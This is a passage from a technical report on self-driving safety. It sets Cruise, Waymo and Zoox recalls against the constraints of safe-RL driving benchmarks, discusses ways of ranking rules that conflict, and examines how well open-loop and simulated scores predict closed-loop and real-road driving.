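| Cruise, September 2022 | Could wrongly predict an oncoming car's path during a left turn | Crash in San Francisco | Software update |
| Cruise, April 2023 | Could wrongly predict the movement of an articulated bus | Car hit the back of a bus in San Francisco | Software update |
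| Cruise, November 2023 | Could pull over after a collision when it should stay still | Dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco | Software update |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle under tow | Two cars hit the same towed truck in Phoenix | Software update |
| Waymo, June 2024 | Could fail to avoid a pole beside the driving path | Car hit a utility pole in Phoenix | Software and map updates |
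| Zoox, May 2025 | Could wrongly predict the movement of a car approaching from the side | Crash in Las Vegas | Software update |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Several minor collisions | Software release of November 2024 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Could drive on before a school bus withdrew its stop signals | Rise in incidents, with 12 citations | Software update |
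| Waymo, May 2026 | Could slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads | Car drove into a flooded section | Weather and map restrictions, with a final remedy pending |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Could enter freeway construction zones and drive at speed | 13 entries in April and May | Software update and operational changes |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Could enter and continue in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents in October and November | Withdrawal from freeways, with a final remedy pending |
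| Waymo, November 2026 | Could disregard manual traffic control | Collision after something obstructed an officer | Software update |

The seven oldest recalls in the table all followed collisions. Of the five since December 2025, only the one on manual traffic control is known to have followed a collision. The other four concern cars that broke a rule or entered a place they should have avoided. This change may have occurred because Waymo has already dealt with many of the simpler causes of collisions. It could also be due to closer attention from school districts and regulators, or to a larger fleet that meets more unusual situations.

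Wrong predictions about another vehicle's movement account for four of the seven older recalls. The school-bus defect also began with a change to prediction, though that error affected which rule the car followed and didn't cause a crash.

### What the filings reveal about testing before release

Waymo tested its August 2025 release, but the school-bus defect still reached public service, and the first known incident came within days of the broad deployment. The failure was rare per mile, though. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 14 million miles between the first citation and the last, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. At that rate, the 50,000 test miles that California requires before deployment would have about a 4% chance of producing a citation. Some incidents did not lead to citations, so the defect was more common than this, but ordinary driving was still an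 inefficient way to find it. Testing a few hundred varied encounters with stopped buses might have revealed it much sooner.

The filings contain very little about how Waymo tested the fixes. The company says that it deployed the school-bus software after "successful validation", but doesn't say whether it did this in simulation, on a closed course, on public roads or in some combination. In an information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation, with the measures and criteria it used. According to a school official, Waymo brought two of its cars to a parking lot for four hours of tests with seven school buses, and two or three more violations followed.

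In both the school-bus and the freeway case, incidents continued after Waymo had installed its remedy, so passing the company's own tests was not enough to show that the behaviour had gone. The remedies may still have helped, and the testing may have been careful. The January incident involved a human error that the school-bus update was not designed to prevent, and the October freeway incidents may have involved layouts of cones and signs that differed from those in the spring. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much either remedy helped without knowing how many buses and closures the cars handled correctly.

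A company could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing, with each remedy, how many stopped buses or closed lanes the test included, how they varied, and how often the old and new software failed. If it reported a few months later how often the new software failed in the same situations on the road, readers could also check directly whether its tests predict what its cars do.

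## Matching benchmark constraints to recorded failures

Many recall filings and crash investigations describe a failure precisely enough to compare it with a benchmark's constraints. Anyone can repeat the comparison using the benchmark's paper or code and the public record of the failure.

### Three questions for each failure

1. Does the benchmark contain the situation? The simulation needs the road users, objects and signals that mattered, and the policy must be able to observe them. A school bus that the policy can't tell from a truck doesn't count.
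2. Would the cost register the behaviour? The answer is "partly" if the cost would register an impact, for example, but not the excessive speed that led to it.
3. Could the tested policy have caused the failure? Suppose the policy knows where everything is at each moment. If it could still make the same mistake, the answer is yes. If the failure depended on a wrong sensor reading, a diagnostic program or a person elsewhere, the answer is no.

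A benchmark covers a failure only if the answer to every question is yes. If a benchmark lacks the situation, it helps to answer the question about cost by imagining the situation added and the cost function unchanged. Otherwise, every missing situation would also count as a missing cost.

The table below applies the questions to MetaDrive's safe-exploration task, which scatters obstacles over its roads and lets the car drive on after a collision. In the verdicts, contact with a person counts as a collision, although the task doesn't simulate people.

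The crash and recall records described earlier cover most of the failures, but not those in two of the Zoox recalls. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a stopped or barely moving Zoox could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections.

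| Failure | Situation in the task? | Registered by the cost? | Possible fault of the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian killed in Tempe, 2018 | No, it has no pedestrians | Yes, as contact | Partly: tracking failed, but the software also waited a second before braking |
| Pony.ai, crash after a shutdown, 2021 | No, the system never shuts down | Yes, as contact | No, a diagnostic function failed |
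| Cruise, left-turn recall, 2022 | Yes, junctions with oncoming cars | Yes, as contact | Yes, it misjudged another car's path |
| Cruise, pedestrian dragged, 2023 | No, it has no pedestrians | Yes, on every step of contact | No, collision software misread the impact |
| Waymo, utility-pole recall, 2024 | Partly: it has other fixed obstacles | Yes, as contact | Partly: the remedy changed both software and maps |
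| Zoox, side-approach recall, 2025 | Yes, crossing traffic at junctions | Yes, as contact | Yes, it misjudged another car's path |
| Zoox, recall over a person beside the car, 2025 | No, it has no pedestrians | Partly: contact, but not moving off beside someone | No, the car lost track of the person |
| Zoox, lane-line recall, 2025 | Yes, junctions with marked lanes | No, crossing a line adds nothing | Yes, it chose the path |
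| Waymo, school-bus recall, 2025 | No, it has no school buses | No, there was no contact | Yes, it put the wrong rule first |
| Waymo, school bus passed on remote advice, 2026 | No, it has no buses or assistants | No, there was no contact | No, the assistant gave a wrong answer |
| Waymo, child hit in Santa Monica, 2026 | No, it has no pedestrians | Partly: the impact, but not the approach speed | Yes, if the approach speed was at fault |
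| Waymo, flooded-road recall, 2026 | No, it has no water | No, water is not an obstacle | Yes, it detected the water and drove on |
| Waymo, construction-zone recall, June 2026 | Partly: cones and barriers, but no closed lanes | No, unless the car hits something | Partly: wrong priority, missed closure or both |
| Waymo, manual-traffic-control recall, 2026 | No, nobody directs traffic | Partly: the collision, but not the disobedience | Partly: public accounts don't separate seeing from deciding |

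The totals are:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Cost | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Policy | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Only the Cruise left-turn recall and the Zoox side-approach recall get three yeses. The utility-pole recall does too if "partly" counts as a yes. These answers are judgements, and another reader might change several of them. The sample is small and was chosen for variety, and half of the failures are Waymo's, so the answers are not an estimate of the share of all failures that the task would miss.

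Four of the 14 failures arose outside the driving policy's control. Another seven could have been at least partly the policy's fault, but the task lacks the situation, a cost signal for the failure, or both. A designer could therefore test for many more of these failures without simulating a camera or a remote-assistance centre.

### Why the failures don't match

Several failures involved no contact. A car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a flooded road or drives down a closed lane has a cost of zero in MetaDrive unless it hits something. Zoox has also recalled software for unexpected hard braking, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), and hard braking also has a cost of zero. Adding the missing costs is fairly easy, because a simulator already tracks the position of every object. It could add 1 to the cost whenever the car passes a bus whose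 stop arm is out. The policy would also need to observe the stop arm, which MetaDrive's 240 distance readings can't show.

Those readings also remove the problem of unrecognised situations. In July, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles whose software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). A simulated policy that receives correct distances through smoke can't fail this way.

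Some situations are hard to recognise even with perfect sensors. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a rolling roadblock that a Waymo tried to pass in California. In this practice, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of it before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind. A benchmark can't include every such situation, but it could keep a few out of training and then test whether the policy becomes more cautious in them.

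Testing what a car does after a crash requires an episode that continues after contact, which MetaDrive's safe-exploration task provides. Its cost per step would register the dragging in the Cruise crash. But the reward favours driving on, because moving 20 feet earns about 6 points for progress and stopping earns nothing. A better test would reward the car for staying still until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it.

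A benchmark could also test remote assistance. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the criteria that the car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether the car may pass a stopped school bus. In the benchmark, a simulated assistant could occasionally tell the car wrongly that it may pass, and the test could count how often the car does so despite a visible stop arm. The score would measure the car and the assistant together rather than the policy alone.

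A benchmark score applies to only one version of a driving policy. To catch a fault introduced by a software update, as the school-bus fault was, a company has to run the same scenarios on the old and new versions and look for any with worse results. The average score could improve even if the new version handles stopped buses worse, provided they are a small part of the test.

### How one total cost handles a conflict

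In the incidents that led to the school-bus recall, and possibly in those that led to the construction-zone recall, Waymo's cars prioritized the wrong rule when two conflicted. An agent trained with a single total cost can make the same mistake.

Suppose a vehicle merges towards a car on a freeway, and the lane on the car's other side is closed with cones. If the car stays in its lane and brakes, it has a 2% chance of a light collision. If it drives between the cones, the chance falls to 0.1%. A collision costs 1, and entering the closed lane costs w. The expected costs are:

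> stay: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02
>
> enter: 0.001 × 1 + w = 0.001 + w

The car does better by entering whenever w is below 0.019. In MetaDrive w is 0, so entering looks 20 times as safe as staying. The estimated 0.1% risk of entering also covers only the dangers the policy accounts for, which may not include a worker standing behind a truck.

If the designer sets w at 0.5, the car stays in its lane, since 0.02 is less than 0.501. But if a truck swerves across and the chance of a collision rises to 40%, the car still stays, because 0.4 is also less than 0.501. Raising the cost of every collision to 100 would make the car avoid the truck, but the car would also enter the work zone to avoid the merging vehicle, since staying beside that vehicle would cost 2 and entering would cost 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Separate costs for light and severe collisions would handle both cases, but the designer would still have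 to decide how small a chance of a severe collision justifies driving into a work zone.

The Lagrange multiplier scales the whole cost, so it changes how much safety matters relative to reward, but not how much a collision matters relative to entering a closed lane. The reward may even be higher for entering the closed lane, because braking reduces progress.

### Separate limits

One alternative is to give each kind of harm its own limit:

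> maximise E[total reward] subject to E[collisions] ≤ d₁ and E[closed-lane entries] ≤ d₂

Each limit has its own multiplier, so if the car enters closed lanes too often, training raises the penalty for that behaviour alone. The designer doesn't have to decide how bad a lane entry is relative to a collision. The results are also easier to read, because a high number of entries is visible even when there are few collisions.

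The limits are still averages, though, so how strict they are depends on how often the conflict arises. Suppose the limit is one entry into the closed lane per 1,000 drives. If the conflict occurs in 1% of drives, the policy may enter the lane in 10% of conflicts. If a benchmark stages the conflict in half of its drives, the same limit allows entry in 0.2% of conflicts. The limits also don't determine which one to relax if no policy can meet both.

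### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out a way to specify priorities directly. The team developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, for its cars. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the scene. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

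Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

> for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y

When every rule has its own rank, the order is lexicographic, meaning the car compares its options on the top rule and moves to the next one only if they tie. Better comfort or progress therefore can't make up for breaking a higher rule. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups rules of equal importance into classes, so the designer ranks the classes instead of every pair of rules.

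A ranking doesn't solve the closed-lane problem by itself. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car can't stop before an obstacle and has to cross a double line to avoid it. Their ranking puts avoiding a collision above staying behind the line, so the car crosses. That seems right when a collision is otherwise certain. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a Waymo swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it.

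With the same order on the freeway, the car would enter the closed lane to cut its collision risk from 2% to 0.1%, or even from 0.11% to 0.1%. A strict ranking can therefore be worse than a sum, because the lower rule has no weight unless the options tie on the higher one. If the closure ranked first, the car would stay in its lane however likely the truck was to hit it.

Censi and colleagues offer a partial solution. They split the rule against collisions, ranking those that would be the car's fault above those that others cause. A designer could rank the rule against entering a closed lane between the two, so that the car wouldn't enter a work zone to avoid a collision caused by someone else's careless merge. But then it also wouldn't enter to escape the truck, unless severe collisions had a separate, higher rule.

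Another solution is to treat small differences as ties. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use a tolerance for each objective in a reinforcement learning method. They note that under a strict ranking, a car might refuse to move at all because standing still gives it slightly more clearance. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts a range of possible future returns for each action, separately for each objective.
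2. For each objective, the method scores an action by how close its whole range comes to the best available.
3. If two actions' scores differ by less than the tolerance, they tie on that objective.
4. The method starts with the top objective, drops the actions that are clearly worse, and passes the rest down to the next.

In the simulator CARLA, this method reached the goal more often than standard versions of the same learning method, and it collided and left the road less often. This is good evidence that a policy can learn from ranked objectives, but it doesn't show that the method would handle closures or school buses.

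The next table applies each approach to the freeway example. The tolerance is 2 percentage points of collision risk, and avoiding collisions ranks above obeying lane closures. Most people would probably want the car to stay in its lane in the first case and to leave its lane in the second if the closed lane was visibly empty.

| Approach | 2% risk of a light collision | 40% risk from a truck |
|---|---|---|
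| One total, no cost for entry | Enters | Enters |
| One total, entry costs 0.5 | Stays | Stays |
| Separate limits | Depends on how often conflicts occur | Depends on how often conflicts occur |
| Strict ranking, collisions first | Enters | Enters |
| Strict ranking, closures first | Stays | Stays |
| Collisions first, with tolerance | Stays | Enters |

The tolerance gives the better answer in both cases, but only because 2 points happens to suit these numbers, and someone still has to choose that value. An extra 1.9% chance of a collision is also a lot to accept if the situation comes up every day.

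### Scoring a ranking

A benchmark needs to turn violations into a score even if the policy follows a ranking of rules. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so four fully ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the score, while breaking the other three adds only 7, so the total preserves the ranking.

This works for a finished drive, in which the car either broke a rule or didn't, but not as a cost for a policy that selects actions with uncertain outcomes. A 2% chance of breaking the top rule has an expected cost of 0.16, while breaking the second for certain costs 4, so the same kind of trade-off returns. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also turns a ranking into a single score, using adjustable parameters so that standard optimisation methods can handle it.

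People also disagree about how to rank the rules. Chang and colleagues tested their default ranking on 92 scenarios in which people had chosen between possible paths for a car. The ranking matched the majority preference in about 81% of comparisons, and adjusting the order for each scenario raised that to between 85% and 86%. Individuals typically agree with the majority about 84% of the time, so a much higher figure would be surprising. The definition of each rule also affects the results, since checking whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 of the resulting choices.

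Explicit rules seem to change what a policy learns. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which rules from the UK Highway Code each contribute separately to the reward. Retraining without the rule on following distance raised violations of that rule from 5.9% to 8.0% and barely affected the others. When the model had learned only from examples, its average score on the rule about priority for vulnerable road users was −1, the worst possible. After reinforcement learning, it scored 0.88 or higher. These figures come from held-out samples, so they don't show how the model would behave over a whole drive, but they suggest that designers shouldn't expect a policy to learn a rule they never score.

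### What other driving benchmarks include

The ScenicRules benchmark fills some of the gaps in MetaDrive's safe RL tasks. It runs in the same simulator, but adds pedestrians and scores 19 rules, including ones for time to collision, clearance, speed limits, lane keeping and hard acceleration. It would therefore register much of what the safe-exploration cost misses in the Santa Monica crash and the Zoox lane-line recall. It has no rules for school buses, flooded roads or police directions. It also has no specific rule for closed lanes, but a designer could apply its drivable-area rule to them by marking them as outside that area.

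CARLA Leaderboard 2 and Bench2Drive also go further. Leaderboard 2 is a public test for driving systems in the CARLA simulator, with long routes and many kinds of traffic scenario. Bench2Drive, from 2024, uses the same simulator but has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenario types. Their published scenario lists compare with MetaDrive as follows.

| Situation | MetaDrive safe exploration | CARLA Leaderboard 2 | Bench2Drive |
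|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Cones and barriers as obstacles | Yes, a construction site blocks the lane | Yes, a construction site blocks the lane |
| Emergency vehicle | No | Yes, one approaches from behind | Yes, one approaches from behind |
| Police directing traffic | No | No | No |
| Stopped school bus | No | No | No |

The existing scenarios differ from the recorded failures. In CARLA's roadworks scenarios, the site blocks the car's own lane, and the car has to find a gap in the next one. A car that ignores the site hits something. The Waymo cars left an open lane for a closed one that they could drive along without hitting anything. A system could therefore pass every CARLA roadworks scenario and still make that mistake.

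The emergency-vehicle scenario tests whether a car lets a vehicle behind it pass. In a rolling roadblock, the police are in front and the car should stay behind them. A policy that learned only to keep out of the way of flashing lights might respond wrongly, much as Waymo's system did when it tried not to obstruct a school bus.

Adding recorded failures to a simulator now takes fairly little work. Chang and colleagues wrote one-paragraph summaries of California crash reports and used a language model to turn them into simulation programs. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor corrections. They built 27 near-accident scenarios this way. Recall filings could supply similar summaries, although the simulator would first need objects such as a school bus with a working stop arm.

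### Are benchmarks only for comparing algorithms?

Researchers can reasonably reply that safe RL benchmarks are meant to compare training methods, not to certify cars. A simple, fast and repeatable task is better for that purpose than a detailed simulation of San Francisco. Nobody should expect MetaDrive to reveal a remote assistant's mistake or a rounding error in a diagnostic program, and missing such failures doesn't make a method's score on it worthless.

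The reply is a good defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help anyone who uses a benchmark score to support a safety claim about a car. It also assumes that the method that does better on the benchmark would do better in the situations that matter. Chang and colleagues found some reason to doubt this. They tested a simple rule-based planner and a PPO policy supplied with MetaDrive, and searched for conditions in which each would break rules. The figures are average violation scores, from 0 (the car broke no rules) to 1 (it broke all of them).

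| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The planner did better than the PPO policy in common scenarios but much worse in near-accidents. The simulator and the rules were the same throughout, so the choice of scenarios alone was enough to change which system did better. Two systems are too few to show how often rankings reverse, and the search for failures makes the scores unsuitable as estimates of everyday performance.

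The choice of cost function could matter just as much when researchers compare methods for handling constraints. A single total cost doesn't show which rules the car broke, so researchers can't tell whether a method would break a traffic rule to avoid a small risk of collision. To compare methods on this point, a benchmark needs to include scenarios in which obeying one rule makes another harder to obey, and to report violations of each rule separately.

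## Whether a better score carries over to realistic simulation and to the road

Choosing a driving policy because it scores higher than another on a simple benchmark makes sense only if it also does better in harder tests and eventually in traffic. Researchers have checked parts of that assumption. Some studies compare open-loop tests, which score a planned path against recorded traffic, with closed-loop tests, in which each of the car's actions affects what happens next. A few compare simulated drives with real ones. None of these studies starts from a safe RL score, so their evidence about benchmarks such as MetaDrive is indirect.

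### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score a drive

NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic. The driving system receives sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The main score for a scene, called PDMS, combines five parts:

> PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

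Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, give the rule for each part.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for one with a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the car is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
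| EP, ego progress | Progress along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve |
| C, comfort | 0 if acceleration, braking or turning exceeds set limits, otherwise 1 |

A faultless plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. A car that stays stopped when it could have moved still scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that is at fault for hitting a pedestrian scores 0.

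Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, uses a different formula. Its Driving Score is the average over all routes of

> RC × p₁ × p₂ × …

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and each p is a penalty for one infraction. The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50. A car that harms nobody but gives up halfway also scores 50, and one that hits another vehicle and finishes scores 60. The Driving Score is therefore a poor stand-in for safety, although researchers often use it as the standard that cheaper tests should predict.

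### Eight methods on both benchmarks

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched published papers for methods with results on both benchmarks and found eight with complete data. The table lists them from lowest to highest Driving Score.

| Method | PDMS | Progress (EP) | No at-fault collision (NC) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
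| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |

The rank correlation follows from the difference d between each method's places in the two rankings:

> rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

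For PDMS, the three lowest methods have the same place in both rankings, SafeDrive moves two places, and the other four methods move one place each. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for collisions, where tied methods share a rank.

PDMS predicts the Driving Score much better than the older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path. Smaller errors should go with better driving, so a good error measure would have a strong negative correlation with the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for seven methods, although the ranks in their table give only −0.14, and both values are too weak to be useful.

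The distance a car covers in four seconds appears to predict its closed-loop score well, and whether it avoids collisions appears to predict it poorly, but eight methods are too few to be sure. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the closed-loop score is about 0.55 to 0.98 for the aggregate score and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions. These intervals overlap so much that the collision measure could predict the closed-loop score as well as the aggregate does.

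A single method can also have a large effect on the correlations. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to about 0.67. iPad, the driving system that Guo and colleagues built, is not among the eight methods. It has a PDMS of 91.7 and a Driving Score of 65.0, apparently under the same rules. Adding it lowers the correlation to 0.83 for the aggregate score, 0.77 for progress and 0.35 for collisions.

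The correlation also depends on the weakest methods, which rank at the bottom of both benchmarks. Among the five methods with the highest PDMS, it falls from 0.90 to 0.6. For leading systems, the correlation is likely to be closer to 0.6, and perhaps lower, because repeated runs of the same system on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points.

The collision scores are also too close together to rank the methods reliably. All are close to 100, and six of the eight are between 98.1 and 98.6. NAVSIM's usual test set has about 12,000 scenes, so a gap of 0.1 points amounts to about a dozen collisions with road users. Even these high scores leave room for improvement. A score of 98.6 implies at least one at-fault collision in about every 70 scenes, which is less than five minutes of driving, although NAVSIM selects difficult scenes.

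Progress has an advantage in predicting the Driving Score partly because the score is itself the percentage of the route completed, before penalties. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying drivable-area compliance by progress, without a collision term, gives the same correlation of 0.90. That formula would be a bad safety test, even though it predicts the Driving Score well. Bench2Drive's success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction, ranks the eight methods in the same order, but it also rewards completion. The study doesn't compare open-loop collisions with closed-loop collisions per mile, which would be more relevant.

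SafeDrive has the best collision score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution, which they say brings penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say their main comparison uses a version of Bench2Drive that leaves speed out of the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit, so slow-driving penalties can't explain the lower rank. SafeDrive may get stuck in traffic, or it may collide more often once other cars react to it, and the published totals don't show which.

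### Comparisons within one model

Differences in sensors, network size and training data complicate comparisons between methods. Comparing versions of one model removes most of these differences. Guo and colleagues tested 20 saved versions of iPad, taken from different points in its later training, in open-loop and closed-loop tests for Bench2Drive. The overall open-loop score and the progress score correlated positively with closed-loop results, but the collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively. Versions that looked safer against recorded traffic therefore tended to drive worse in closed-loop simulation.

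Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is the recorded traffic, which can't react. A car that edges into a gap may hit a recorded vehicle that would have slowed down for it in a closed-loop test. A car that waits avoids this collision but may never find a gap. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. Versions of a single model late in training may also differ too little to rank reliably. Comfort also had a negative correlation, probably because many Bench2Drive scenarios require sudden braking.

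A study from Waymo gives a more encouraging result. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers trained models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how the road users in recorded scenes would move. They then briefly trained them to plan a path for the car alone and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The other road users were a mixture of recorded ones and simulated ones that could react. As training compute grew, open-loop error and the number of closed-loop failures both fell, roughly along a curve of the form

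> failures = a × (compute)ᵇ + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that more compute would not remove.

A failure here was either a collision that the car caused or a drive in which the car made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The researchers adjusted each model so that the ratio of too much progress to too little was similar across models. That makes the comparison fairer, but the total number of failures doesn't show whether collisions fell at the same rate as the other failures. A model could have fewer failures overall because it matched the human driver's progress more closely, even if it caused just as many collisions.

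The Waymo result and the iPad result may both be right. Enlarging a model a hundredfold probably improves nearly everything it does, so the improvement will show up on almost any reasonable test. Versions of iPad late in training differ mainly in how they trade caution against progress, so the choice of test matters much more when comparing them. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found another exception to the rule that scale helps. When they combined several prediction models with planners, in some cases a model with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the original or better. More accurate open-loop predictions didn't always lead to better driving, partly because some predictions changed too much from one moment to the next.

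Reinforcement learning shows a similar benefit from scale. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that models trained with it collided and left the road less often in unfamiliar simulated scenes as the number of training scenes rose to 10,000. This supports training on more varied roads, but all the scenes came from one simulator, so the result isn't evidence that a ranking in one simulator carries over to another.

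### Testing recovery from small errors

A single four-second plan can't show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. If it drifts half a metre to the left, it then has to drive from a position that the human driver never occupied. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add such positions to NAVSIM without running a full closed-loop simulation:

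1. The system plans four seconds from a real recorded scene and receives a score, s₁.
2. The benchmark supplies images of the same scene from other positions, rendered in advance. They lie up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at various distances along the road.
3. The system plans another four seconds from each position and receives a score for each.
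4. A weighted average of these scores gives s₂. Positions close to where the system's own first plan ended have the most weight.
5. The final score is s₁ × s₂.

The score at each stage is an extended version of PDMS:

> NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalizes driving in the wrong direction, and TLC penalizes disobeying traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort. The benchmark ignores a violation if the human driver committed it too. This avoids penalizing a car for crossing a line to pass a parked truck, but it could also excuse bad driving.

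Cao and colleagues compared this score with closed-loop results in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. They tested 83 planners, 37 that followed fixed rules and 46 that had learned from data. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.89 for the two-stage test and 0.83 for a single stage. The larger sample makes this far better evidence than the comparison of eight methods. The two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the nuPlan simulation.

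The agreement is partly a result of how the comparison was designed. Cao and colleagues dropped the three measures that nuPlan doesn't support, so the remaining ones probably overlap with nuPlan's own score. The comparison also included ten planners that followed simple constant motion, and including a few very poor systems makes a high correlation easier to achieve. All the planners received exact information about their surroundings, so the correlation doesn't measure how closely the rendered images match what a camera would see.

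Testing from displaced positions reveals differences that the ordinary test misses. On the public leaderboard, GuideFlow and SimScale both have a collision score of 99.5 from the recorded positions, but GuideFlow scores 91.4 and SimScale 94.5 from the displaced ones. A separate check suggests that rendering isn't the main cause of such drops. One camera-based system scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions and 44.2 from the displaced positions.

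A safe RL benchmark such as MetaDrive is a closed-loop test, so it can show how errors build up, which NAVSIM can't. But all these comparisons check scores only against results in another simulator. Cao and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their score correlates with performance on real roads.

### Paired drives in simulation and on the road

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured how far each model's planned actions differed from a human driver's in recorded data, then let the models drive a simulated car in CARLA and a radio-controlled car with a camera. In CARLA, the link between these errors and driving performance was even weaker than earlier studies had found. It improved by over 13% when they gave more weight to moments at which the model was uncertain, meaning that its answers varied when they randomly switched off parts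 of its network. The improvement was larger on the radio-controlled car, but the test road had only five turns and three pedestrian crossings.

The most direct evidence for a full-size car comes from *Sim2Val*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia. They used recordings of 138 drives through intersections and 75 around curves, all with the same driving policy. A simulator reconstructed each scene from its recording, and the policy drove it again. They measured the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the car's average distance from the centre of its lane in both the real and simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both measures, and was 0.995 for distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections.

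Luo and colleagues use this agreement to get a more precise estimate from a small number of real drives. The technique, called control variates, works as follows:

1. Measure the quantity of interest in n real drives and in simulated versions of the same drives.
2. Simulate k further scenes of the same kind, for which no real result is needed.
3. Check whether the n paired scenes were unusually easy or hard, by comparing their simulated average with the simulated average of the k further scenes.
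4. Correct the real average for the difference, using a factor β that depends on how closely the real and simulated results move together.

> estimate = real average − β × (simulated average of the n pairs − simulated average of the k others)

Suppose the car keeps an average of 10.6 metres from the nearest vehicle in 100 real drives and 11.0 metres in their simulated versions. In 800 further simulated scenes, the average is 10.0 metres, so the real drives apparently took place in lighter traffic than usual. If the real distance rises by one metre for each metre the simulated distance rises, the best value of β is 800/900 = 0.89, and the estimate becomes 10.6 − 0.89 × (11.0 − 10.0) = 9.7 metres.

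A constant error in the simulator doesn't affect the result here. If the simulator always added 2 metres of clearance, both simulated averages would rise by 2 metres and the correction would stay the same. The correlation would also stay the same, even though the simulator would show many near misses as comfortable passes. A correlation of 0.995 therefore doesn't mean that the simulated clearance matches the real clearance.

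The method reduces the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, by a fraction

> ρ² × k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The table applies this to the intersection data, with 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones.

| Correlation between simulation and road | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
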